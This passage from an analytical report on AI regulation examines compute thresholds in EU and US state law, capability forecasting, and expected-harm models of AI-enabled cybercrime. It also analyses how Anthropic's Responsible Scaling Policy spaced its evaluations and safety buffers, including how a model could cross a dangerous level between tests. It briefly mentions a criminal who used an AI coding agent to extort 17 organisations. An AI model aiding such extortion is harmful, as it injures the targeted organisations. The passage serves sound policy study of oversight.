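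Mathematics was the main exception, since newer models exceeded the old curve more often than intended. In a separate analysis by model size, the 98% quantile for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems between the earliest and latest dates in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of these gains may come from more training data, because developers can spend more compute on a model without making it larger. A limit based on the early mathematics results would still have been far too permissive for the later models.

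The curves held up better on 2,400 further models that were not on the leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. Again, the main exceptions were in mathematics. But the tests between periods covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so they show whether a curve still holds after new methods arrive, but not whether it can predict the results of a run ten times larger than any before it.

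The 98% quantile also describes variation between models, which is different from the regulator's uncertainty about T. If developers build 50 models near the cap and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one exceeds the curve. Related models tend to have similar results, so the real chance would be somewhat lower. Still, a cap that many developers use needs a higher quantile than a cap for a single run, and an allowance for error in the curve itself.

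A regulator could afford to update the curve often. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose the most informative models to test, and recovered nearly the same curves at about a fifth of the testing cost. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% of the cost was enough.

### Forecasts during a training run

A training run's early results are evidence about how it will end. Hu and colleagues propose using a neural network to forecast the rest of a run from its first 20%. The network takes as input the accuracy measured so far on a task and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of text. It then predicts five quantiles of the accuracy at a later point, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

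Lee and colleagues had trained their network on synthetic curves. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on about 9,500 accuracy curves from 144 real training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. On new runs, including models of up to 12 billion parameters, the median forecast had an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve. The network also generalised to tasks it had not seen in training.

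Almost all of the improvement came from using the history of accuracy instead of a fixed formula. Giving the network the average loss as well as accuracy did not improve its predictions, but adding the individual token probabilities helped a little. So for someone monitoring a run, the best evidence of how a model will perform on a task is its earlier performance on the same task.

The range between the 10% and 90% quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes, and it contained 77.6%. This is good calibration overall, but a capability limit depends on the upper end of the range, and the figure does not show how many of the other 22.4% fell above the range rather than below it. If most fell above it, the forecasts would understate the chance of an unexpectedly capable model. The network also gives no quantiles above 90%, so a regulator that tolerates only a 5% or 1% chance of danger would have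 to retrain it or guess the shape of the tail.

These forecasts need results from the first part of a training run, so they cannot set a cap before training, but they could help a developer decide whether to pause a run. Hu and colleagues tested a similar decision by asking which of two runs would finish with the higher accuracy. The network was right 76.6% of the time and the S-shaped curve 63.7%. All the tasks were classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, and performance at writing a working exploit may follow a different pattern.

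### From capability to expected harm

Even a perfect forecast of ability leaves open how much harm the ability would cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, splits the annual harm from each type of attack into three factors:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, summed over all types of attack. The paper multiplies this by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower when only approved customers can use the model, and can be higher when anyone can download the weights.

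The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on security. It includes direct losses, response costs and defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which the paper treats as a lower bound. It matters whether $500 billion is a mean or a median, because an expected-harm calculation needs the mean of each input.

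For the extra damage from AI to stay below $1 billion a year, the paper calculates that safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. This implies extra damage of about $67 billion a year if access were public. Changing only the baseline gives:

| Cybercrime damage without AI | Extra damage with public access | Exposure that keeps it below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
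| $100 billion | $13 billion | 7.5% |
| $500 billion | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $133 billion | 0.75% |

The estimated annual harm from public access exceeds $1 billion in every row, whichever baseline is used, but the strength of the safeguards a developer would need varies by a factor of ten. The full uncertainty is wider, because most of the other inputs are the researchers' own judgements. The $1 billion figure is also only loosely comparable with the estimate, because it comes from a Californian law and refers to a single incident, while the estimate covers a year of attacks.

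For these reasons, the paper's proposed minimum threshold applies when a model completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, and does not depend on the dollar figures. The harm calculation helps explain why this level matters and how effective safeguards would have to be.

### Inputs that rise together

Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives the expected number of successes only if the two are uncorrelated. With AI they are probably correlated, because a tool that works well attracts more users and lets each of them make more attempts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent's ability raised both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

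We can calculate this effect in the running example, where the success rate p follows an S-shaped curve around the uncertain dangerous level T and a model with 10^26 FLOP has an average success rate of 11.4%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers make 1,000 × p attempts a year, or 18 attempts at a success rate of 1.8% and 500 at 50%. The number of successes a year is then 1,000 × p².

| Method | Successes per year at 10^26 FLOP | Largest run that keeps successes to five a year |
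|---|---|---|
| Plug-in rule, T = 27 | 0.3 | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Average attempts × average success rate | 13 | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Attempts × success rate, averaged over T | 56 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The second method uses the whole distribution for each input separately and still underestimates the harm by a factor of four. Its average of 114 attempts includes both cases where the model is nearly useless and few people try and cases where it works well and hundreds try. Almost all the harm comes from the cases where it works well. A regulator that ignored the link between how well the model works and how many people try would set the cap about 3.5 times too high.

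The same problem arises within a single attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates the success rate of a multi-stage attack by multiplying the success rates of its stages, each conditional on success in the earlier ones. This is correct when the rates are known, but uncertainties about the stages are likely to be correlated, since a model that is better than evaluators expected at finding vulnerabilities may also be better than they expected at writing malware. The paper acknowledges that it neglects this correlation.

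Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model has an average success rate of 50% at each. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. But if the model is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% success rate at every stage, or weak, with 20%, the average for each stage is still 50%, but the attack succeeds 16.4% of the time, more than five times as often.

Correlation can also lower the risk, because it reduces the chance that at least one of several attempts works, as in the earlier example of ten people attempting the same task. If an attacker can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each method has an independent 50% chance of working, at least one works 75% of the time. With the strong and weak models above, the figure falls to 66%. A regulator therefore cannot correct for correlation by adding a fixed margin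 to the final estimate, and has to represent which quantities depend on which.

### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

A Bayesian network does this with a diagram whose arrows connect the uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. In the five-stage example, one arrow would run to each stage from "the model is strong", and each stage's table would contain the 80% and 20% success rates.

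Test results can also update the network's predictions. If evaluators see the model complete the first stage once, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 80%, and the predicted chance that it completes the other four stages becomes 33%. A calculation that treated the stages as independent would leave that prediction at 6%, because success at one stage would provide no information about the others.

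Jackson and colleagues propose such networks for setting thresholds on cyber risk. They object that many company thresholds depend only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. The wording is also often vague. Microsoft, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill. The AI company Magic has an unusually specific threshold, which a model meets if it reduces an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. A network could combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences, and users could revise its probabilities as new incidents occur.

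Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. They break the threat into variables that someone could measure and connect, including how realistic, well personalised and numerous the messages are. They do not propose a single threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* comes closer to a number that an auditor could check, but its simpler formula leaves out dependencies that a network could include.

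The two approaches are compatible, since N, P and h can all be quantities in a network. For a compute cap, T would be at the top, with arrows to the number of attempts and the success rate. The last row of the table above comes from this network.

Larger networks need much more information. A yes-or-no outcome that depends on five other yes-or-no quantities needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and for rare attacks there may be no data on most combinations. Experts can fill the gaps with judgement or simplify the tables, but the output then reflects those choices. Leaving out an arrow between two quantities also assumes that they are independent given the rest of the network, even if nobody considered whether they are.

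## Fixed compute limits in law as algorithms improve

European Union law sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and laws in three American states set one of 10^26 FLOP. These thresholds stay fixed until amended, while better training methods keep letting developers build more capable models with the same compute.

### What the thresholds do

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
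| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 10^26 | For large developers, a yearly independent audit among other duties |
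| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10^26 | Notify the federal government of training plans, report on security and safety tests |

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. A provider can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

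The state definitions are more rigid. California's statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A more efficient model just below that threshold falls outside the definition, however capable it is. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

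The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law does too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in the US to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

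The EU can change its compute threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, without reopening the whole AI Act. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. Those changes need the Legislature's approval, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out. In New York, a new state office will include any recommended updates in yearly reports from 2028.

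Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that no policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number. Later that year, the European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the EU figure is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimated that training a model at that level costs tens of millions of euros. That purpose concerns how a model ranks against others, not the chance that a dangerous model would use less compute. Neither Article 51 nor the Californian definition attaches a probability to its number.

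A threshold's purpose determines which way it should move. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise as developers' largest runs grow, while one meant to catch a fixed dangerous ability has to fall as better methods make that ability reachable with less compute. Under Article 51, the Commission must consider both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, with the aim of keeping the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. Their reasons to raise one are evidence that the covered models pose little risk and a growing number of small developers who would have to comply.

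### Reporting triggers and caps

Under all of these laws, a training run's size can trigger reporting and other duties, but it does not make the run illegal. An international cap on training would forbid runs above a set level. The same forecast should usually lead to a lower number for a trigger than for a cap, because imposing duties on a harmless model does much less harm than forbidding it.

In the running example, the cap of 7 × 10^25 FLOP assumed that setting it too high was nineteen times as bad as setting it too low. A trigger set too high lets some dangerous models escape scrutiny, and one set too low creates needless paperwork. If the first error were 999 times as bad as the second, the quantile rule would put the best trigger at the 0.1% quantile of T, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a tenth of the cap, although both are based on the same beliefs about where danger begins.

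A regulator that held the illustrative distribution and chose the legal trigger of 10^25 FLOP would be treating missed danger as about 470 times as bad as needless coverage. With the other legal trigger, 10^26 FLOP, the ratio would be only 12. Legislators did not start from this distribution, but the example shows how much a tenfold change in the trigger can change the implied ratio.

### Better methods under a fixed limit

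If training methods become g times as efficient every year, then after t years a fixed limit of C FLOP allows as much effective compute as C × g^t FLOP would have at the start. On the base-10 logarithmic scale of the running example, the limit rises by t × log g relative to the dangerous level.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts existing estimates of g, the annual growth factor in algorithmic efficiency, between 1.8 and 5.3, and says the pace is uncertain. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate within that range since EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, a model trained in October 2026 with just under the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can match one that would have needed between 5 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods, or roughly 5 to 110 times the threshold.

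The table shows the running example if the regulator sets the cap at the 5% quantile and leaves it unchanged for two years. The first and third rates are the ends of Epoch's range, and the last is a much faster rate for comparison.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute allowed after two years | Chance that danger begins below the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times the original | 5% |
| 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 18% |
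| 3 times | 9 times | 39% |
| 5.3 times | 28 times | 66% |
| 16 times | 256 times | 96% |

Even the slowest of these rates more than triples the risk that the regulator originally accepted.

Work done after the main training run has a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute as the main run, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of in 2024. California counts fine-tuning toward the legal total, but this adds too little compute to reflect most of the gain in ability. A developer could stay below 10^26 FLOP and still release a model as capable as one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only the main run, because the scaling laws describe only that run and developers fine-tune the same model many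 times.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

A regulator that doesn't know g has to average over its possible values, and the result depends on whether it averages before or after compounding. Suppose it considers yearly gains of 3-fold and 16-fold equally likely. (The rates and weights are illustrative, and the higher rate is well outside Epoch's range.) Over two years, effective compute grows either 9-fold or 256-fold, with a mean of about 132-fold.

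A point prediction would give a lower figure. The geometric mean of 3 and 16 is 6.9, and two years at that rate give 48-fold growth. The ordinary average is 9.5, which gives 90-fold growth. The true mean is higher than both because growth compounds, so the fast rate raises the mean more than the slow rate lowers it. The mean is 1.4 times the geometric-mean prediction after one year, 2.8 times after two and 14 times after four.

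On a logarithmic scale, the averages agree. The two possible gains are 0.95 and 2.41 orders of magnitude, and their mean is 1.68, the logarithm of 48. A regulator that works in orders of magnitude and only wants the mean of T can use the geometric-mean rate without error. But the quantiles still differ, because uncertainty about the rate widens the distribution of T, and the quantile rule depends on that width.

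The next table gives the largest cap that keeps the chance of danger from models below the cap to at most 5% until the next revision. Both columns use the full distribution for the original value of T. The first column uses a single algorithmic progress rate of 6.9, and the second gives equal weight to rates of 3 and 16.

| Time until the next revision | Cap with a single rate (FLOP) | Cap with both rates (FLOP) |
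|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| One year | 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 1.5 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^23 |

Using the single rate makes the cap 1.4 times too high if it has to last one year and three times too high if it has to last two. How long the cap has to last matters more than which method is used to set it. Using both rates, a regulator that can revise the cap after one year can allow fifteen times as much compute as one that has to wait two.

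The lowest figure in the table is less compute than Chinchilla used in 2022, which shows how badly a long-lived cap works when progress is fast. The example leaves out evidence from models that developers have already trained. If careful tests of those models found no dangerous capability, the results would rule out the lowest values of T and allow a higher cap.

### How many models cross the line

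Algorithmic progress makes the models just below a fixed compute threshold more capable, while growing budgets and better chips push more models above it. If regulators underestimate how many models will exceed the threshold, they will not have enough staff to supervise them.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold up to 2028. They first project the total compute available for AI, then assume that 40% of it goes to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divide that amount among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models in each tenfold size band together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band below. They also assume each year's largest model uses roughly 5% to 50% of all training compute. They run the simulation 1,000 times with different values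 of the uncertain inputs and report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

One forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. A regulator could use this interval to decide how many staff to hire. If it hired enough for 165 models, it would have a 50% chance of being short-handed. If a shortage of staff were nineteen times as bad as an equal surplus, it should plan for 306 models.

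Epoch AI's forecast starts from the largest training run of each year, which it derives from investment, the price-performance of chips and the length of the run. It then spreads the other models below that run according to the historical pattern. It gives three scenarios, with the largest computing cluster costing $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion by 2030. The forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the state laws, are:

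| End of year | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario (range of scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 2029 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Both forecasts use the same database of notable models, yet Epoch's median for 2027 is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval. At least one of the forecasts therefore omits a good deal of uncertainty.

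Part of the reason is how Kumar and Manning handle growth in total compute. They had two estimates, 3.4 times a year from another forecast and 6.3 times a year from the historical data. They gave the first three times as much weight, which produced a central rate of 4.1, and then added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate is more than four standard deviations above that centre, so the simulation almost never produces the growth that occurred from 2017 to 2023.

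If the weights are meant as probabilities, the regulator should compound each rate before averaging. Over four years, this gives mean growth of about 490-fold, while compounding the blended rate gives about 290-fold. Kumar and Manning show results for other weights in an appendix, but their main intervals do not account for the disagreement between the two sources.

Epoch's intervals are incomplete in a different way, because each scenario's 80% interval covers only the inputs that are the same in all three scenarios, such as chip efficiency. The scenarios differ in their assumptions about the larger uncertainties, including investment, and Epoch doesn't say how probable each scenario is. A regulator would have to assign those probabilities itself to find the 95th percentile.

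Both groups checked their methods against past data. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contained all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, but their inputs came partly from the same years, so this did not test the method on new data. For the end of 2024, their method estimated 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's records showed 24. In April 2025, there were about 30 above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Epoch had recorded six of the 30 in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, within Kumar and Manning's interval of 32 to 64.

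It is too early to tell from these counts whether the intervals for 2028 are wide enough. Later counts will be harder to make because leading developers now publish fewer details of their training. Epoch counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

A threshold tied to the largest existing model would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning estimate that between 14 and 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest one, with 90% intervals that range from 6 to 35. Hooker proposes a similar threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year. Such thresholds would make a regulator's workload more predictable but would not keep the risk constant. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario, a threshold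 at one-tenth of it rises 21-fold in two years, whether or not the models it no longer covers are safe. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the compute needed to reach a given dangerous capability falls to one-ninth over the same period.

### Is compute too uncertain to use?

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have set them, are likely to fail. She argues that nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has 4.5% as many parameters. She also notes that training compute excludes the compute a model uses when it runs, and that vague rules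 for counting FLOP give developers loopholes.

The comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they compare numbers of parameters, and a small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a large one. But they show that better data and methods can matter more than scale, and the estimates of yearly efficiency gains support the same conclusion.

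Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude proxy for risk, but they reply that Hooker overlooks its role as a first filter before capability tests. They consider compute better than the alternatives for this purpose. Developers can calculate it easily in advance, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to evade, since using less compute generally makes a model less capable. And because compute tracks cost, the threshold mostly spares small companies. If regulators require precautions based on compute alone, Heim and Koessler think developers should be able to drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

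This answer works well for harmless models above the threshold, because tests can release them from further duties. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody outside the company may examine them. The uncertainty Hooker describes is therefore a reason to set the filter's threshold low and to add another way of identifying efficient models, as the EU does with its power of designation. That uncertainty is a much stronger objection to a cap, because no later test can correct the mistake of forbidding a harmless training run. Hooker's alternative, an index that combines several measures of performance, would probably track risk better, but a developer could not calculate it until the model existed.

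### The case for one fixed number

A developer can find out whether a planned run will cross a fixed number, an advantage that a probability lacks. As Pinsent Masons notes, the EU Act's reasoning is that training takes enough planning for providers to know in advance. California's yearly review has to favour simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

A fixed compute limit is also harder to dispute. Suppose the law instead banned any run with more than a 5% chance of reaching the dangerous level. For a run of 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a regulator with the illustrative distribution would calculate a chance of 24%. A developer that put the mean of T at 28 instead of 27 would calculate 1.6%. Each could defend its forecast, and they would have the same dispute before every large run. The developer would usually know more about its own methods and have more to gain from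 an optimistic forecast. With a fixed limit, the dispute happens once, when the regulator chooses the number, and everybody can take part.

These are good reasons to put one number in the rule, but they do not favour a point forecast over a full distribution as the way to choose it. A regulator can start from a full distribution, apply the quantile rule, get 7 × 10^25 FLOP, round it to 10^26 with little loss and publish only that. Developers would comply with it in the same way as with a limit of 10^27 FLOP taken from the best estimate.

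Publishing the distribution alongside the rule would still help the regulator decide when to revise the rule. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", but nobody can tell from the threshold alone when that is. A regulator that had published its distribution and its 5% tolerance could commit to a revision once the chance of danger below the cap reached 10%. In the running example, the chance would reach 10% after twelve months if efficiency grew 1.8-fold a year, six months at threefold and four months at 5.3-fold. A yearly review like California's would be frequent enough only at the slowest of these rates, and the Legislature would still have to pass the change.

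## Safety margins and the spacing of evaluations

AI developers also set limits for themselves, and they usually allow for uncertainty in a forecast by leaving a fixed safety margin. A margin chosen to fit a predictive distribution can give the same limit as the distribution itself. In the running example, the best cap for a cost ratio of 19 is 1.15 orders of magnitude below the best estimate of T, so the rule "set the cap at one-fourteenth of the best estimate" gives the same cap as the full calculation.

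That margin is the product of 1.645, which reflects a 5% tolerance for danger below the cap, and 0.7, the standard deviation of the forecast. If a developer publishes only the product, outsiders can't tell whether a fourteenfold margin reflects these values or a 1% tolerance and a standard deviation of 0.49. They also can't tell whether the margin is still large enough when the forecast becomes less certain.

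### Anthropic's first scheme

Anthropic (2023) quantified its safety margin in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with a set of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they required. Anthropic committed to test its models for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also committed to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

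The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a 6x buffer in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. The buffer was larger than the 4x interval between tests so that training could continue while evaluators worked.

If a model reached the warning level before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk. If the test was too cautious, with a buffer of more than 6x, the company would write a new one. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If it was already past that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the model's weights and consider deleting them.

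Suppose the buffer is exactly 6x, with the warning level at 1 unit of effective compute and the dangerous level at 6. In the worst case, the model passes a test just before it reaches 1 and is next tested just before it reaches 4. The first test to show that the model is above the warning level therefore comes no later than 4/6, or two-thirds, of the dangerous level. Effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches the dangerous level.

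The result depends on testing during training. If a developer tested only finished models, each with ten times the effective compute of the last, its models could go from just under 1 unit to just under 10 without a test in between, well past the dangerous level. But Anthropic acknowledged that tests during training are harder to interpret because the model has not yet had all its fine-tuning.

The remaining factor of 1.5 also has to cover improvements that effective compute doesn't capture. Anthropic planned to track effective compute with measures such as the model's loss on a test set, which may not reflect better tools or prompting. If such improvements had the same effect as increasing compute 1.5-fold every three months, or about fivefold a year, they could use up the rest of the margin between two scheduled tests.

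### When the buffer is uncertain

A 6x buffer is a point prediction of how much more compute turns a model that just reaches the warning level into a dangerous one. Nobody can observe that amount before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the distance between the two levels, in orders of magnitude of compute, is normally distributed with mean log₁₀ 6 = 0.778 and standard deviation 0.3, which is a factor of two. The standard deviation is invented, so the results illustrate how margins work rather than estimate the real risk under Anthropic's policy.

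Let s be the distance from the warning level to the first failed test. It can be anything from 0 to log 4 = 0.602. The model passes the dangerous level before that test if the true buffer is smaller than s, which has probability

Φ((s − 0.778) / 0.3)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable lies below x. In the worst timing, s is 0.602 and the probability is Φ(−0.587), or 28%. With an exact buffer it was zero.

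The developer does not know where the warning level lies between two tests. If every position is equally likely on the logarithmic scale, the probability is the average over s:

(1/0.602) ∫ Φ((s − 0.778) / 0.3) ds, from s = 0 to 0.602

This comes to 8.5%, which is well below the worst case because the risk is concentrated in the unlucky timings. If a test falls right at the warning level, the chance that danger came first is only 0.5%, and if it falls at twice the warning level, the chance is 5.6%.

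Raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the chance from 4% to 36% in the worst timing, and from 0.3% to 18% on average. To keep the worst case below 5%, the developer would have to know the buffer with a standard deviation of 0.107, a factor of only 1.28 in compute.

The developer can also reduce the risk by testing more often or by moving the warning level further down. With the standard deviation back at 0.3:

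| Intended buffer | Test interval | Chance danger comes first, worst timing | Average over timings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 4x | 28% | 8.5% |
| 6x | 2x | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 12x | 4x | 5.6% | 1.2% |

With the worst timing, only the ratio of the buffer to the interval matters, so halving the interval has the same effect as doubling the buffer. But shorter intervals require more testing, while a larger buffer makes the developer pause earlier, perhaps for models that would have been harmless. Anthropic anticipated that higher safety levels might need a more conservative buffer or tests at every doubling of effective compute.

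All of these figures are correct only if a test always detects a model above the warning level. If a test sometimes missed one, the figures would be higher.

### Equal steps, unequal risks

Under a predictive distribution, the risk usually differs from one fourfold increase in compute to the next, although a fixed testing interval treats them all as equally risky. In the running example, suppose a developer has tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and found that it lacks the dangerous capability. The developer then scales up compute in fourfold steps, keeping its training methods fixed, and tests for the capability itself after each step. The table gives the chance that the capability first appears within each step, assuming that all earlier tests were accurate and found nothing.

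| Step (FLOP) | Chance that danger begins in this step |
|---|---|
| 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 | 2% |
| 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 11% |
| 1.6 × 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^26 | 30% |

If the developer instead allowed a 5% risk at each step, the first step could increase compute by a factor of 7.3, but a step starting from 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP could increase it by a factor of only 1.35. The fixed interval is therefore stricter than necessary at the start and far too loose near the best estimate of T.

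Under Anthropic's first policy, the company would internally forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level. These forecasts could have guided the spacing of evaluations, but they were only meant to inform executives and the board, and the policy had no rule for changing the buffer or the interval in response. The 4x and 6x figures would apply whether a forecast gave a 2% or a 30% chance of reaching the next safety level.

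### What became of the buffer

Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. That month it also admitted that the evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

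Anthropic made the change because the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), though it still described one as an aspirational goal. Version 2.0 instead asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance, and for an affirmative case that the model was far enough from each threshold. It kept the 4x interval but extended the time limit from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to make the tests thorough.

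Doubt about a buffer's size is a reason to make it larger, or at least to state a range. Anthropic was right that it could not defend 6x as an exact figure, but an informal estimate gives outsiders less to check. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and tests every 4x, a developer would need a 12.5x buffer to keep the chance of passing the dangerous level before the next test to 5% or less, even with the worst timing.

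Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The company explained there that it could not yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. The new version also changed what happens at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under version 3.4, it commits to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors, though it remains free to pause in others. A safety margin gives a developer time to act, so its value depends on what the developer has promised to do with that time.

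The current thresholds are in words, and the policy now sets its schedule by the calendar. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. A fixed period of time covers more effective compute when progress is faster. To explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress, Anthropic gives the example of a 9-fold yearly increase in effective compute becoming an 81-fold increase. At those two rates, effective compute would grow as follows:

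| Time | At 9-fold a year | At 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09x | 1.18x |
| 3 months | 1.7x | 3x |
| 6 months | 3x | 9x |

A six-month gap between evaluations is within the old 4x test interval at the slower rate, but larger than the whole 6x buffer at the faster one. Neither rate is a measurement, but the speed of progress has become a practical question. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* reports a November 2026 analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration.

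### A threshold based on expectations

In version 3.4, the threshold for AI systems that automate AI research builds in a margin by using a forecast. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Because an expected doubling is enough, the company can act before the acceleration happens.

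Anthropic used this provision in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are consistent because one is about an existing model and the other is a forecast.

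The policy does not specify how confident Anthropic must be to "expect" something. If the word means "more likely than not", the threshold triggers when the probability of a doubling passes 50%, which is the plug-in rule applied to the median. A company that considered a late warning nine times as bad as an early one would act at 10%. "Plausible", the standard for whether automation is the cause, suggests a much lower probability than "expect". The threshold therefore seems to involve two different tolerances, and the policy gives no figure for either.

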